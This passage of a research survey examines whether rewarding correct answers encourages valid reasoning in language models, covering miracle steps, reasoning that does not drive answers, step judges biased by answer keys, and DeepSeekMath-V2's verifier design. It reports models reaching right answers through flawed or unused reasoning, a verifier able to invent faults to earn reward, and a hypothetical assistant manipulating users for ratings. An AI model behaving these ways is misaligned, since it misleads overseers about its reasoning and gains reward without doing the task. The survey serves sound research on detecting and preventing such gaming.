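| All steps correct | 194 | 18 |
| At least one wrong step | 194 | 591 |

In this sample α is 194/212, or 92%, and β is 194/785, or 25%. The assumption holds by a wide margin, but the theorem needs it to hold for each problem separately. Pooling the problems probably exaggerates the gap, because solutions to easy problems are more likely to have both right answers and flawless working.

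Half of the solutions with right answers contain a wrong step. Of the 1,928 steps in those solutions, 350 (18.2%) are wrong. If all the solutions formed one GRPO group, flawed solutions would have an average advantage of −0.29, because most of them get the wrong answer. But a flawed solution that reached the right answer would have an advantage of +1.25, the same as a flawless one. Training on answers can therefore discourage flawed reasoning on average while reinforcing every flawed solution that reaches the right answer.

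### Counting only soundly reasoned answers

Wen and colleagues developed their theorem in response to a puzzle about Pass@K, the chance that at least one of K attempts has the right answer. Models trained on answers did better than their base models on a single attempt, but the base models often caught up when K was large. Some researchers concluded that the training only helps a model find the same answers in fewer attempts.

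Wen and colleagues suspected that many of the base models' right answers came from bad reasoning. In one of their examples, a competition problem about a rhombus whose corners lie on a hyperbola, the base model treated the rhombus as a square, made further mistakes, and still reached the correct answer of 480.

Their alternative measure, CoT-Pass@K, counts an attempt only if both the answer and the reasoning, or "chain of thought", are correct. If D out of G sampled solutions to a problem qualify, the measure is

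CoT-Pass@K = 1 − C(G − D, K) / C(G, K),

where C(n, K) is the number of ways to choose K items from n. The fraction is the chance that K solutions drawn at random include none that qualify.

They compared Qwen2.5-32B, a base model, with a version trained by rewarding only its answers. The base model caught up with the trained one on Pass@K and sometimes overtook it. By CoT-Pass@K, however, the trained model stayed ahead on the 2024 and 2025 AIME competitions at every K up to 1,024. The gap was especially large on the 2025 problems, which appeared too late for the base model to have seen them. The difference was less clear on two easier benchmarks, and the trained model was no better than the base model on Minerva, which includes many physics problems.

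A high score at K = 1,024 shows that a model can produce a sound solution somewhere among many attempts, but it is weak evidence of how the model usually reasons. Wen and colleagues' repeat of the training run provides better evidence. The share of right answers with sound reasoning began to rise almost immediately and kept rising. However, after 180 training steps, a substantial fraction of the policy's solutions still contained flawed reasoning, even though it answered most of the easier training questions correctly nearly every time. On the harder questions, accuracy rose faster than the share of right answers with sound reasoning.

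### Reward models that learn more than their labels

Outcome labels may also encourage validity through the reward models trained on them. Uesato and colleagues trained an outcome reward model that agreed with human step labels 85% of the time, but with outcome labels, the kind it was trained on, only 77% of the time. They suspect that it is easier for a model to recognise correct steps than to work out the answer internally and compare it with the one given.

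This affected the policies they trained. One policy learned directly from its own solutions that had right answers, and 12.4% of its right-answer solutions contained a wrong step. The rate was 5.5% for another policy, which learned from solutions that the outcome reward model scored highly. Both policies started from the same base model, used the reward model to select their final solutions, and used no human step labels.

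The reward model helped because it predicted outcomes imperfectly. A perfect predictor would give the face-mask solution the highest score, since that solution ends with the right answer. Developers can't count on such errors persisting as reward models improve.

Uesato and colleagues warn that their result may be specific to mathematics, where wrong steps are unlikely to produce right answers. In other settings, undesirable behaviour may earn more reward. For example, an assistant rewarded for user satisfaction could raise its ratings by manipulating users.

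### How wrong reasoning reaches right answers

Uesato and colleagues found signs that, even in grade-school mathematics, training on answers leaves more reasoning errors than imitating good solutions. One model started with five worked examples in its prompt and was then trained repeatedly on its own solutions that reached the right answer. The other was trained to imitate solutions written by people. The models gave wrong answers at nearly the same rate, 23.5% and 22.3%, but among solutions with right answers, 19.8% of the first model's contained a wrong step, compared with 11.4% of the second's.

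These rates are uncertain. They are averages across two raters who judged each solution. The rates would be 7.9% and 4.8% counting only solutions both raters objected to, or 31.7% and 18.0% counting those at least one objected to. Uesato and colleagues published five randomly chosen "errors" from the answer-trained policy and judged that one was only a blank line.

The comparison also doesn't show that answer rewards made reasoning worse, because the paper gives no error rate for the first policy before training. When the researchers added answer-based training to the second policy, which had imitated people, its error rate went from 11.4% to 12.1%, but the change was not statistically significant. It is safer to conclude that the second policy learned something about sound reasoning from human solutions that the first did not learn from answer rewards.

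Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, studied how flawed solutions succeed. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model on answers, and four annotators reviewed its solutions to 170 problems, from school competitions to olympiads. The annotators found six kinds of right answer by wrong steps:

| Kind | Example | Count |
|---|---|---|
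| Neglected preconditions | Dividing by x without checking that x isn't 0 | 34 |
| Numerical coincidence | Crossing out both 6s in 16/64 to get 1/4 | 22 |
| Inductive overgeneralisation | Testing n = 1, 2 and 3, then declaring a rule for every n | 21 |
| Miracle steps | Writing the correct x = 1003 after confused working that doesn't lead to it | 21 |
| Unverified assumptions | Assuming without proof that the largest triangle is equilateral | 18 |
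| Outcome irrelevance | Getting the sign of x wrong when the question asks for its absolute value | 15 |

These flaws vary in seriousness. Someone who divides by x without checking that it is nonzero has left a gap that one more line would fill, and a teacher might let it pass. A miracle step is more serious because the written working no longer explains the answer.

To find out where such answers come from, Mang and colleagues made the model answer without any working and collected its 64 most likely answers. These included the correct answer for 33% to 73% of problems, depending on the benchmark. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 64 different random guesses would include the correct one 6.4% of the time. The model's 64 answers included the correct one for 83% of problems on which it had produced a miracle step, compared with 63% of problems on which its solutions had other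 kinds of flaw.

The model can evidently produce some answers without relying on its written reasoning. Mang and colleagues think it memorised some of them before this training began. They acknowledge that the evidence is correlational, and that easy problems or good estimation could also contribute.

Stronger models made similar mistakes. Mang and colleagues selected 32 questions on which the small model had reached right answers only by flawed reasoning. Human annotators found flawed reasoning behind 4 of GPT-5's 29 right answers and 12 of o4-mini's 25. In one case, GPT-5 overlooked the possibility of a zero denominator. These aren't general error rates, since both models date from 2025 and the questions were unusually likely to expose the problem.

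### Reasoning that makes no difference to the answer

If a model can reach an answer without its written reasoning, that reasoning may not affect the reward. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues, 2026) tests for this with two measures.

"Causal importance" measures how much the model's answer changes when its reasoning is cut short. The reasoning is cut off after each token (a word or part of a word), and the model is forced to answer. The score is the average difference, over all the cut-off points, between the probability the model then gives its original answer and the probability it gives that answer after the full reasoning. A score near 0 means the model's answer was fixed before it wrote the reasoning.

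To measure "sufficiency", they delete the final answer from the reasoning and give the rest to another model, gpt-4o-mini, which answers once with the original question and once without it. The score is 1 if the two answers match and 0 if they don't.

After a 3-billion-parameter model was trained on answers to 40 kinds of puzzle, including small sudokus, geometry and matrix manipulation, the causal importance of its reasoning fell on 19 kinds and the sufficiency fell on 17. Both measures improved reliably only on puzzles where accuracy rose by more than 50 percentage points. On some matrix puzzles, accuracy improved while the reasoning shrank to a vague plan with no intermediate matrices.

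The researchers also trained a model to answer immediately, with no reasoning. On puzzles where both scores had ended below 0.15, this model was about 5 points more accurate on average than the one that reasoned. On the other puzzles, the model that reasoned was 18 points more accurate. Low scores therefore seem to occur on puzzles where the model didn't need to write out any reasoning.

Neither measure tests whether reasoning is valid. If a model miscalculated 7 × 13 as 81 and used that product to answer correctly that the last digit is 1, its reasoning could score well on causal importance because the model relied on it. Valid reasoning that the model ignored would score 0.

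Even so, the results matter for Wen and colleagues' theorem. If the answer to a problem doesn't depend on the written reasoning, it is equally likely to be right whether or not that reasoning is valid. Then α equals β, and rewarding correct answers makes valid reasoning neither more nor less likely.

### How the pressure fades

The two sides' findings are compatible, because answer rewards favour valid reasoning only to the extent that invalid reasoning fails. Suppose half of a policy's solutions reason correctly, and 90% of those reach the right answer. The theorem's formulas then give the following results as invalid reasoning becomes more successful:

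| Success rate of invalid reasoning (β) | Average advantage of valid reasoning | Share of right answers with valid reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.80 | 90% |
| 50% | 0.44 | 64% |
| 80% | 0.14 | 53% |
| 90% | 0 | 50% |
| 95% | −0.09 | 49% |

At 95%, training on answers actively discourages valid reasoning.

Wen and colleagues expect β to fall during training, but answer rewards can also raise it. Invalid reasoning comes in many kinds, and the reward reinforces whichever kinds work. Suppose 30% of a policy's solutions are valid and succeed 90% of the time, 60% contain ordinary mistakes and succeed 10% of the time, and 10% use a shortcut, such as a memorised answer, that succeeds 95% of the time. Invalid reasoning as a whole succeeds only 22% of the time, so the theorem's assumption holds. Yet the average advantages are

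valid reasoning: +0.96

ordinary mistakes: −0.66

shortcut: +1.06.

Training reinforces the shortcut most. If each kind of solution becomes more or less common in proportion to its advantage, valid reasoning rises from 30% of solutions to a peak of about 68%. By then ordinary mistakes have almost disappeared and the policy is right 90% of the time. Valid reasoning then begins to decline, because it works 90% of the time and the shortcut works 95% of the time. This decline doesn't contradict the theorem, because the theorem's assumption no longer holds.

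The example's numbers are invented, but the pattern could explain why Wen and colleagues saw reasoning improve from the start of training and still found many flawed solutions late in the run. The flaws could also have persisted simply because, once nearly every answer is right, GRPO has few wrong answers to compare with the right ones, which leaves the model little to learn from.

Developers can partly control β, the chance that invalid reasoning passes the outcome test, through the tasks they choose. A guess is right about half the time on a yes-or-no question, but an unfamiliar problem with a long numerical answer is hard to answer by guessing or recall. An invalid Lean proof never passes the checker, so β is 0 and the outcome test enforces validity. Most other work, such as giving advice or writing reports, has no comparable test.

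### Adding a reward for the reasoning

A reward for validity can favour a policy that an answer-based reward would not, as in the choice between policies A and B. Mang and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro, a large model from Google, write a ten-point marking scheme for each training problem. The schemes were meant to accept any valid method but deduct marks for faults such as missing conditions and unexplained jumps. The researchers then trained a smaller model to apply the schemes and used its scores in place of the answer-based reward.

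On AIME 2024, Verified Pass@1024, which like CoT-Pass@K requires sound reasoning, rose from 26.7% to 62.6%. Its gap with ordinary Pass@1024 narrowed from 31.2 to 21.3 points. Ordinary Pass@1024 therefore rose by about 26 points, so most of the improvement came from solving more problems, and a smaller part came from correct answers being supported by sound reasoning more often.

Miracle steps fell by 71%, from 175 to 50. Neglected preconditions fell from 232 to 113, but errors that didn't affect the answer rose from 67 to 118. Mang and colleagues attribute this rise to more detailed working, which gives more chances for mistakes. In one example, the rubric-trained model derived the answer properly and then made an arithmetic mistake in an unnecessary final check. These counts exclude solutions that Gemini gave full marks, so they could understate the errors of a model trained to get full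 marks under Gemini's schemes.

The human labels show a much smaller change. Annotators judged 152 of the answer-trained model's 403 right-answer solutions (38%) unsound, compared with 153 of the rubric-trained model's 457 (33%). That difference could easily be due to chance. The rubric reward clearly helped the model find sound solutions, but the evidence that its right answers became much more trustworthy is weaker than the fall in miracle steps suggests.

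Xie, Zhao and colleagues attached each item in a marking scheme to a particular step. Their 8-billion-parameter model averaged 72.5% on six mathematics benchmarks, compared with 69.0% when one rubric score covered the whole solution and 67.3% for a strong method that rewarded only answers. On 30 AIME 2025 problems, 14 of 30 solutions (46.7%) had a right answer and no wrong steps, compared with 10 of 29 (34.5%) with whole-solution scores. Right answers containing a wrong step fell from two to none, but these counts are too small to support a conclusion. The AIME comparison also didn't include a model trained only on answers.

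Rewards can also encourage a model to use its reasoning. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues added either causal importance or sufficiency to the answer reward. Raising one generally raised the other, and accuracy stayed about the same. Because a model could raise its sufficiency score by restating the question in its reasoning, they also tried a stricter version that deletes such restatements, and the gains remained. Unusually, the causal-importance reward can be computed without anyone judging the reasoning. It still changes the goal, since the outcome score is the same whether or not the model uses what it writes.

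Imitating a few good examples first was even more effective. On eight puzzles where both scores were near zero, the researchers had the model imitate 64 explanations by a stronger model before training it on answers. Causal importance ended at about 0.4 instead of 0.05, sufficiency ended at about 0.65 instead of below 0.1, and accuracy also ended higher. Like Uesato and colleagues' comparison, this suggests that what a model writes before answer-based training strongly affects how it reasons afterwards.

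### Who decided what was valid

The studies used different judges and gave them different information.

| Study | Judge of the reasoning | Information and instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Uesato and colleagues | Two people per solution | A full reference solution |
| Wen and colleagues | An 8-billion-parameter model, run three times | No reference answer |
| Mang and colleagues | Gemini 2.5 Pro for the main results, people for a subset | The correct answer |
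| Xie, Zhao and colleagues | A language model | The correct answer, with an instruction to assume that earlier steps were right |
| Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues | None for validity, gpt-4o-mini for sufficiency | The reasoning, with and without the question |

The judges' standards also differed. Wen and colleagues' judge had to reject reasoning with missing steps, and Mang and colleagues' judge had to look for unproved assumptions but forgive mistakes that the model corrected. Xie, Zhao and colleagues' judge could pass a step that followed correctly from an earlier false one. The error rates of 20%, 38% and 50% among solutions with right answers therefore couldn't be ranked even if the studies had used the same models and problems.

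Model judges may also be unreliable in ways that depend on the answer. Mang and colleagues' study needs particular care because Gemini wrote the marking schemes, scored the examples that trained the reward model, and judged the final results. Their human check found no sign that Gemini favoured the rubric-trained model. It was strict with both models, passing about 3% of the solutions that people considered unsound and rejecting about 17% of those they considered sound.

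Human judgment is also an imperfect standard for valid reasoning. Uesato and colleagues' raters agreed on 87% of the solutions with right answers, but most of those solutions were fine, so two raters who approved nearly everything would also have agreed often. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for this and is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was only 0.34. Solutions with wrong answers often contained a clear mistake, but when the answer was right, raters had to decide for themselves whether an odd step was an error.

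## Whether judges of steps check the reasoning or the answer

A judge can read every step of a solution and still base the verdict on the final answer. Suppose a problem asks for the last digit of 7 × 13, and a solution claims that 7 × 13 = 81 and answers 1. The answer is correct, so a judge with the answer key might pass every step. If the answer had been wrong, the same judge might have looked harder and found the false multiplication. Anyone with the key could predict much of this judge's labeling, so a step label is independent of the outcome only if the judge assessed the step itself.

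It therefore matters what information judges have when they label steps. Some judges, whether people or models, have the correct answer or a full reference solution, while others have neither. A reference answer can stop a judge from repeating the model's mistake, but the judge then knows whether to expect an error before checking any steps. Judges who see later steps can use them to find an earlier mistake, though they also see the model's final answer.

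### Eight judges with and without the answer

In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) measured how much seeing a reference answer changes a judge's verdicts. They had GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each write a solution in numbered steps to 79 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions on many subjects. They added no mistakes to the 237 solutions, of which 130 had a right answer and no false step, 83 had a wrong answer, and 24 had a right answer and at least one false step.

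Eight language models then acted as judges and looked for the first false step in each solution. Balanced accuracy is the average of how often a judge flags flawed solutions and how often it passes sound ones, so guessing gives 0.5.

| What the judge received | Balanced accuracy | Flawed solutions with the first false step located |
|---|---|---|
| The solution only | 0.637 | 26.1% |
| The solution and a reference answer described as unverified | 0.712 | 29.1% |
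| The solution and a reference answer described as known to be correct | 0.796 | 37.9% |
| Its own earlier verdict, then the known correct answer | 0.783 | 41.8% |
| One step at a time, with no later steps and no reference answer | 0.614 | 19.6% |

Knowing the correct answer helped judges detect errors only when the solution's answer was wrong. On those 83 solutions, the share that judges flagged rose by 29.9 percentage points. On the 24 solutions with right answers and false steps, the share fell by 8.3 points (95% confidence interval −19.6 to +3.0). This fall could be due to chance, but there was no sign of a gain, even though the instructions warned judges that a right answer can follow a false step.

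A program that only compared final answers would score 0.888 on these solutions, higher than the judges' average of 0.796, even though it would miss all 24 solutions that reach a right answer by wrong steps. Qwen3-32B, a small model that did little better than chance without the answer, flagged 96.2% of the wrong-answer solutions when given the answer. Fable 5, the best judge without the answer, flagged 98.8%.

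It is reasonable for a judge to use the answer this way. Every wrong-answer solution in the set contained an error, but only 24 of the 154 right-answer solutions (16%) did, so a judge who learns that an answer is right should think an error less likely. But the part of the verdict that is based on the answer adds no information beyond what an outcome label would have supplied.

The answer helped judges locate errors, though less than it helped them detect that one existed. It also raised the share of verdicts on flawed solutions that blamed a step after the true first error, from 20.9% to 34.7%, as one might expect if judges worked backwards from the conclusion. In *Correct Prediction, Wrong Steps?*, Ling, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave four model judges the correct answer on PRMBench, a test of finding bad steps, and found no consistent gain. Eleven of their 12 comparisons showed no significant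 difference, and the effect in the other was tiny. PRMBench scores verdicts on individual steps, and knowing the answer helps less with those than with deciding whether a solution contains any error.

### Swapping the reference answer

Solutions with right answers may differ from those with wrong answers in other ways, so Yeadon and colleagues also ran an experiment in which they kept the solutions fixed and changed only the answer they told the judges was correct. Seven of the eight judges took part.

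For the first swap, the researchers took 82 solutions with wrong answers and presented each solution's own wrong answer as the correct one. Judges flagged these solutions 65.9 percentage points less often than when they had the true answer, and 38.9 points less often than when they had no reference answer. In 177 cases, a judge without a reference answer had located the first false step exactly. The same judge passed the solution in 2 of those cases when it had the true answer and in 98 when it had the false one. These judges could find the errors, but the apparent confirmation of the conclusion stopped them from reporting more than half.

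For the second swap, the researchers took 50 sound solutions and replaced the correct answer in the answer key with a wrong one that another model had given to the same question. Flagging rose by 58.0 points. Judges newly flagged a solution in 199 cases, and in 165 of them (83%) they blamed an intermediate step instead of the conclusion. Anyone who saw only these labels would take them for judgments of the reasoning, although only the answer key had changed.

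Better judges were no less likely to be misled by a wrong reference answer. Without a reference answer, Fable 5 flagged 83.3% of the solutions with wrong answers and Gemini 3.1 Pro flagged 84.1%. When each solution's wrong answer was given as the correct one, their rates fell to 19.2% and 26.8%.

Answer keys can be wrong in ordinary use too. Yeadon and colleagues closely reviewed 99 of the exam's physics questions and considered 16 of the reference answers incorrect or physically defective. They corrected the faulty answers to the questions they kept. A developer who gave judges the original key and told them to trust it would have had them trust some wrong answers.

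The swaps are stronger evidence than the 24 solutions with right answers and false steps. Those solutions are few, and their labels are uncertain. The lead author had to settle the labels for 16 of them, and the labelling process used the reference answers, so it may have missed subtle errors in other right-answer solutions. Most of the errors were also minor. Eight were in explorations or were later repaired, seven were in side claims, and seven were calculation errors that didn't affect the result. Only two solutions lacked a valid argument for their answer. One was for a question about whether a violin's resonance frequency moves up or down when a mute is added. The model answered "down" because the amplitude decreases, and the frequency happens to decrease as well.

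The first swap depends only on whether the final answer is wrong, which is much easier to establish. But it measures how judges respond to a false answer key, not how well they work with a reliable one. The solutions also contained ordinary mistakes, so neither swap measures how well judges would catch errors that a model had learned to hide.

### How far people agree about steps

Judges who ignore the conclusion may still disagree about the steps. In a pilot for the physics study, six annotators independently reviewed 18 solutions. Pairs of annotators agreed 93.0% of the time on whether the final answer was right and 85.9% on whether the solution contained an error. They agreed on the first false step only 43.4% of the time, or 64.3% if neighbouring steps counted as a match. The largest source of disagreement was how to treat exploratory reasoning.

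Disagreement between annotators limits how much information a label can carry about a shared standard. If two annotators apply the same standard and make independent mistakes at the same rate, agreement of 85.9% on a yes-or-no question implies that each is wrong about 7.6% of the time, because 0.924² + 0.076² is about 0.859. If the two answers were equally likely beforehand, one label carries about 0.61 bits, compared with 1 bit for a label without errors.

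The limit is tighter for the location of an error. Two annotators who each find the right step with probability a will agree at least a² of the time, so agreement of 43.4% means a is at most about 66%. If an error is equally likely to be in any of ten steps, its exact location carries 3.3 bits of information. An annotator who is right 66% of the time, with mistakes spread evenly over the other steps, provides about 1.3 bits. The loss would be smaller if mistakes tended to fall next to the true step, and larger if annotators shared the same mistakes, because agreement would then overstate their accuracy.

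Unlike a single verdict on the whole solution, a step label gives the location of an error. Credit assignment needs that location, but it is the least reliable part of the label. Eighteen solutions are too few for precise estimates, but the main set of solutions gave a similar result. When physicists and a separate review by language models both named a false step, they chose the same one 51.4% of the time, compared with 15.1% expected by chance.

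Raters can agree more when they judge each statement separately. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) had experts review every sentence of arguments about surgery, law and Lojban, a constructed language. The experts agreed on 80% to 84% of sentences. Cohen's kappa was 0.66 for Lojban, 0.58 for surgery and between 0.51 and 0.53 for law. Uesato and colleagues' raters had a kappa of 0.34 on solutions with correct answers. More careful reading would not resolve some of the remaining disagreement, because the Lojban experts disagreed about the standard itself, specifically whether breaking certain rules makes a sentence ungrammatical.

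### Checking proofs without a reference answer

Strong models can find many errors without a reference answer. In *Hard2Verify*, Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) collected 200 solutions that GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 had written to 80 recent olympiad-level problems. About 78% of the solutions were to open-ended problems, which a program can't grade by comparing a short answer with a key. Fifty-two annotators labelled all 1,860 steps with the help of official solutions. On average, a solution took 90 minutes to grade and 63 to review. The model judges received only the problem and the solution being judged.

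The main score, balanced F1, is ProcessBench's F1 calculated over correct and incorrect steps instead of sound and flawed solutions.

| Judge | Correct steps passed | Incorrect steps caught | Balanced F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 94.4% | 78.7% | 85.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 88.2% | 78.6% | 83.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 97.5% | 43.7% | 60.4 |
| Zhang and colleagues' 72-billion-parameter reward model | 89.5% | 22.1% | 35.5 |
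| GPT-4.1 | 98.2% | 14.1% | 24.7 |

Weak judges failed by marking nearly everything correct. Judges ranked roughly in line with their ability to solve hard problems, so a judge without an answer key may need to be able to do much of the mathematics itself. More time to reason also helped, raising the score of the open model gpt-oss-120B from 61.5 to 74.6.

These scores overstate how well judges find the source of an error. Pandit and colleagues count a step as incorrect if it relies on an earlier mistake, even if its own logic is sound. After 1 + 1 = 3, for example, they also count 3 + 5 = 8 as incorrect. A judge that finds the first mistake can therefore label many later steps correctly just by detecting that they depend on it. When the task was to name the first incorrect step, GPT-5 scored 69.7. Zhang and colleagues' reward model scored 37.3, though it scored 78.3 on the same task in ProcessBench.

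Not all newer models have improved on GPT-5's score. Wang, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Jury*, measured 85.3 for GPT-5.4 with the original instructions and 83.9 with their own, more elaborate ones. With the latter, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 73.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro 69.5. Opus was usually right when it flagged a step but missed more than a third of the errors.

They also combined three copies of gpt-oss-120B into a "jury". Each copy listed errors independently, and then either the copies debated their findings or another judge merged the lists. The jury beat Opus, Gemini and Claude Sonnet 4.6 by up to 12 points and cost 8% to 16% as much as Opus.

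Another approach limits what the judge sees. In *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*, Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues (2026) had a model rewrite each proof as short modules, each with its own premises, conclusion and argument. A judge then checked one module at a time, assuming that any results the module cited were correct. Most checks therefore couldn't be influenced by how the whole proof ended. With GPT-5.4 mini and eight runs per proof, the method caught about 90% of the incorrect steps in Hard2Verify. An ordinary judge run eight times caught about as many but raised more false alarms. The method had a larger advantage on 100 research papers containing 109 errors that their authors later corrected, and there it also found more of the errors than the ordinary judge did.

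### Finding the flaw behind a correct verdict

A judge can correctly reject an argument for the wrong reason. To test for this, Recchia and colleagues asked models to detect and explain each flaw, and had another model compare the explanations with an expert's. On a set of science questions, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet were almost equally good at telling correct solutions from flawed ones, with F1 scores of 0.69 and 0.70. But GPT-4o identified the same error as the expert in 41% of the flawed solutions, compared with 65% for Claude.

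One of the programming tests closely resembles the problem of right answers reached by wrong steps. Judges read a program together with an argument about whether it worked. When the argument reached the wrong verdict, the best model identified the flaw 61% of the time and a human expert 60%. When the argument reached the right verdict by faulty reasoning, these rates fell to 24% and 26%.

These models date from early 2025, but the human experts did just as badly, so the difficulty isn't limited to weak models. Part of it may come from the scoring, which required each explanation to match one particular expert's, so a judge who found a different but real flaw could get no credit.

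### Where an error shows and where it began

Judges often notice a mistake only when a later step makes its consequences obvious. *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) therefore checks each step in two directions. Let Iᵢ be 1 if the problem and the earlier steps support step i, and let Oᵢ be 1 if step i supports step i + 1. A forward check stops at the first step where Iᵢ is 0. A two-way check stops at the first step where either Iᵢ or Oᵢ is 0.

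They prove that the two-way check never stops later than the forward check and sometimes stops earlier. No rule based only on the values of I can always find the two-way stopping point, because two solutions can have identical values of I and different values of O. But this result concerns where a problem becomes visible rather than where it began. A perfect judge would reject an invalid step immediately, because the earlier steps wouldn't support it. Looking ahead helps judges who miss errors or who need later steps to understand an earlier one. It can also mislead them, since a sound step fails the second test if the next step relies on something else.

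Their full method re-examines such mismatches, lists their possible origins, and rewrites each possible origin to see whether the inconsistency disappears. On flawed grade-school solutions, it located the first error more often than a forward-only method by 0 to 6 percentage points, depending on the model. The gain was larger on longer chains of arithmetic, where accuracy rose from 46.6% to 56.5% on the largest problems. On medical reasoning, one model went from finding the first error in 27.6% of flawed solutions to 40.0%, but from accepting 81.8% of sound solutions to 71.1%.

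Hiding later steps would keep the conclusion from influencing the judge, but it would also remove the evidence those steps provide. In the physics study, judges who saw one step at a time did slightly worse than those who saw whole solutions. Judging one step at a time also required a separate decision at every step, which gave judges more chances to raise a false alarm, so the missing steps may not explain the whole difference.

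A developer can also have the judge commit to a verdict before it sees the correct answer. When Yeadon and colleagues then revealed the answer, judges flagged 93.8% of the wrong-answer solutions they had first passed, but only 18.0% of the solutions they had first passed that had right answers and false steps. The judges also withdrew some correct flags on right-answer solutions with false steps. A developer who stores the first verdict separately keeps those flags and can still use the revised verdict to locate errors in wrong-answer solutions.

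## Why the line between process and outcome depends on how the task is described

A developer can hide the answer from a judge only if the answer is separate from the working, and in many tasks it isn't. Suppose a solver adds the first 100 odd numbers by pairing 1 with 199, 3 with 197 and so on, which gives 50 pairs that each add up to 200. If the task was to find the sum, the outcome is 10,000 and the pairing is the process. If the task was to prove that the sum is 10,000, the pairing argument is the outcome.

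A solver notices that 1, 1 + 3 and 1 + 3 + 5 equal 1², 2² and 3², and concludes from these three cases that the first 100 odd numbers add up to 100². This solution passes if the task was to find the sum, but fails if the task was to prove that the sum is 100².

Whether a label is independent also depends on how the task is worded, because the definition takes the outcome test as given. If the test checks whether the answer is 10,000, a label marking the second solver's reasoning as wrong relies on a standard outside the test. If the test requires a valid proof, that same label is the outcome label.

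### A single score for a whole proof

In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to write proofs in ordinary prose. They object to rewarding final answers because flawed reasoning can lead to a right answer and many theorems have no numerical answer to check. Their instructions turn every "find" task into a "prove" task by requiring the solution to also prove that its answer is right.

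A second model, the verifier, reads each proof without a reference solution, lists the faults it finds and gives one score. A complete and rigorous proof gets 1, a generally sound proof with minor errors or omissions gets 0.5, and a fatally flawed one gets 0. Mathematicians scored an initial set of proofs, and the researchers rewarded the verifier for matching those scores.

This left a loophole. If the experts had given a proof 0.5, the verifier could predict 0.5, invent a fault to justify it and still earn the full reward. Shao and colleagues therefore trained a meta-verifier to check whether the reported faults exist and justify the score. The verifier's reward became

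format × (1 − |predicted score − expert score|) × meta.

"Format" is 1 if the verifier's report follows the required layout and 0 otherwise, and "meta" is the meta-verifier's rating of the report, so the verifier can now lose its whole reward for inventing a fault. The average rating rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the scores stayed as accurate as before. But the ratings came from the meta-verifier itself, so part of the rise could reflect features that this particular model happens to rate highly.

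The model that writes the proofs also has to assess its own work. Its reward is

format × (0.76 × proof + 0.24 × assessment).

"Proof" is the verifier's score. "Assessment" is the accuracy of the model's own score multiplied by the meta-verifier's rating of its self-criticism. If a proof is fatally flawed, the model earns up to 0.24 by explaining the flaw and nothing by rating the proof perfect. If a proof has minor errors, the model earns up to 0.62 by reporting them and at most 0.50 by reporting none.

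Human experts graded the final model's best proofs. The model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition in which the best human score was 90. To get these results, the search began with 64 proofs per problem and 64 verifier reports per proof, or 4,096 reports per problem before any proof was revised.

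OpenAI defines process supervision as feedback on each step. By that definition, DeepSeekMath-V2 uses outcome supervision, because each proof gets one score and training applies it to every step alike. But the verifier has to read the steps to produce the score, and one bad step can reduce it to 0. The score depends on how well the reasoning meets a standard, but it doesn't assign credit to individual steps. The same is true of the whole-solution verdicts in Lightman and colleagues' smaller experiment.

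### Turning rules about steps into conditions on results

Any rule about what a solution may contain can become part of the outcome test. In the |x| problem, a test that checks only the last line can't distinguish a solution with the valid step x = −5 from one with the false step x = 5. If the developer defines the outcome as the whole text, the test can require that the text end in 5 and contain no false step. Similarly, the rule "Don't open private files" can be restated as the outcome "finish with a log that shows no private files opened."

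Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, give a general version. They start with a ranking of histories, where a history records everything an agent has observed and done. The ranking also covers gambles between histories. If it meets four standard conditions of rational choice, a theorem by von Neumann and Morgenstern assigns each history h a number u(h), so that one gamble ranks above another exactly when its average u is higher. The reward for taking step t after history h can then be

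r(t; h) = u(h·t) − u(h),

where h·t is the history with the new step added. Over a whole solution, these rewards add up to the u of the finished history minus the u of the starting point. The same ranking can therefore take the form of one score at the end or a reward at every step.

In the |x| problem, suppose u is 1 for a right final answer, with 1 subtracted if the text contains a false step. Writing x = −5 adds 0 and the answer adds 1, for a total of 1. Writing x = 5 adds −1 and the answer adds 1, for a total of 0. A single reward of 1 or 0 at the end would rank the two solutions in the same order. Unlike a potential Φ, u doesn't have to return to zero at the end, so the penalty for a false step doesn't cancel out.

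Bowling and colleagues point out that this reward generally requires a complete memory of the history. That is a small problem for a language model, which already reads the text so far before writing each step. Rules about what the model relied on are harder to include, because the text may not show it. To enforce such a rule, a developer would have to add the model's internal activity to the history.

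### Rules that a reward cannot express

Which tasks a reward can express depends on what the state includes. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, study rewards that depend on the current state and action but not on how the agent got there. They consider tasks specified as a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, or a ranking of sequences of states and actions. For each type, they prove that there are tasks no such reward can express. One is "always move in the same direction" on a grid where the state records only the agent's position.

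Suppose a solution has two steps, each of which can measure angles in degrees or radians, and the designer accepts either unit but forbids switching. Let the reward at step two be c for degrees and d for radians, whatever unit step one used. Degrees throughout beats degrees followed by radians only if c is greater than d, and radians throughout beats radians followed by degrees only if d is greater than c, so no values of c and d work. If the state also records the unit from step one, the designer can reward step two for matching it.

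Such tasks aren't rare. Abel and colleagues drew random sets of acceptable policies for small environments, typically with four states and three actions, and in nearly every setting there were some sets that no reward could express. Rewards could express a smaller share of the sets as the acceptable policies became more varied. But the study excluded rewards based on history, partly because the number of possible histories grows so quickly with length that such rewards may be impractical to learn. The theorem's limits on what a reward can express therefore depend on how the state is described, and adding history to the state removes many of the obstacles.

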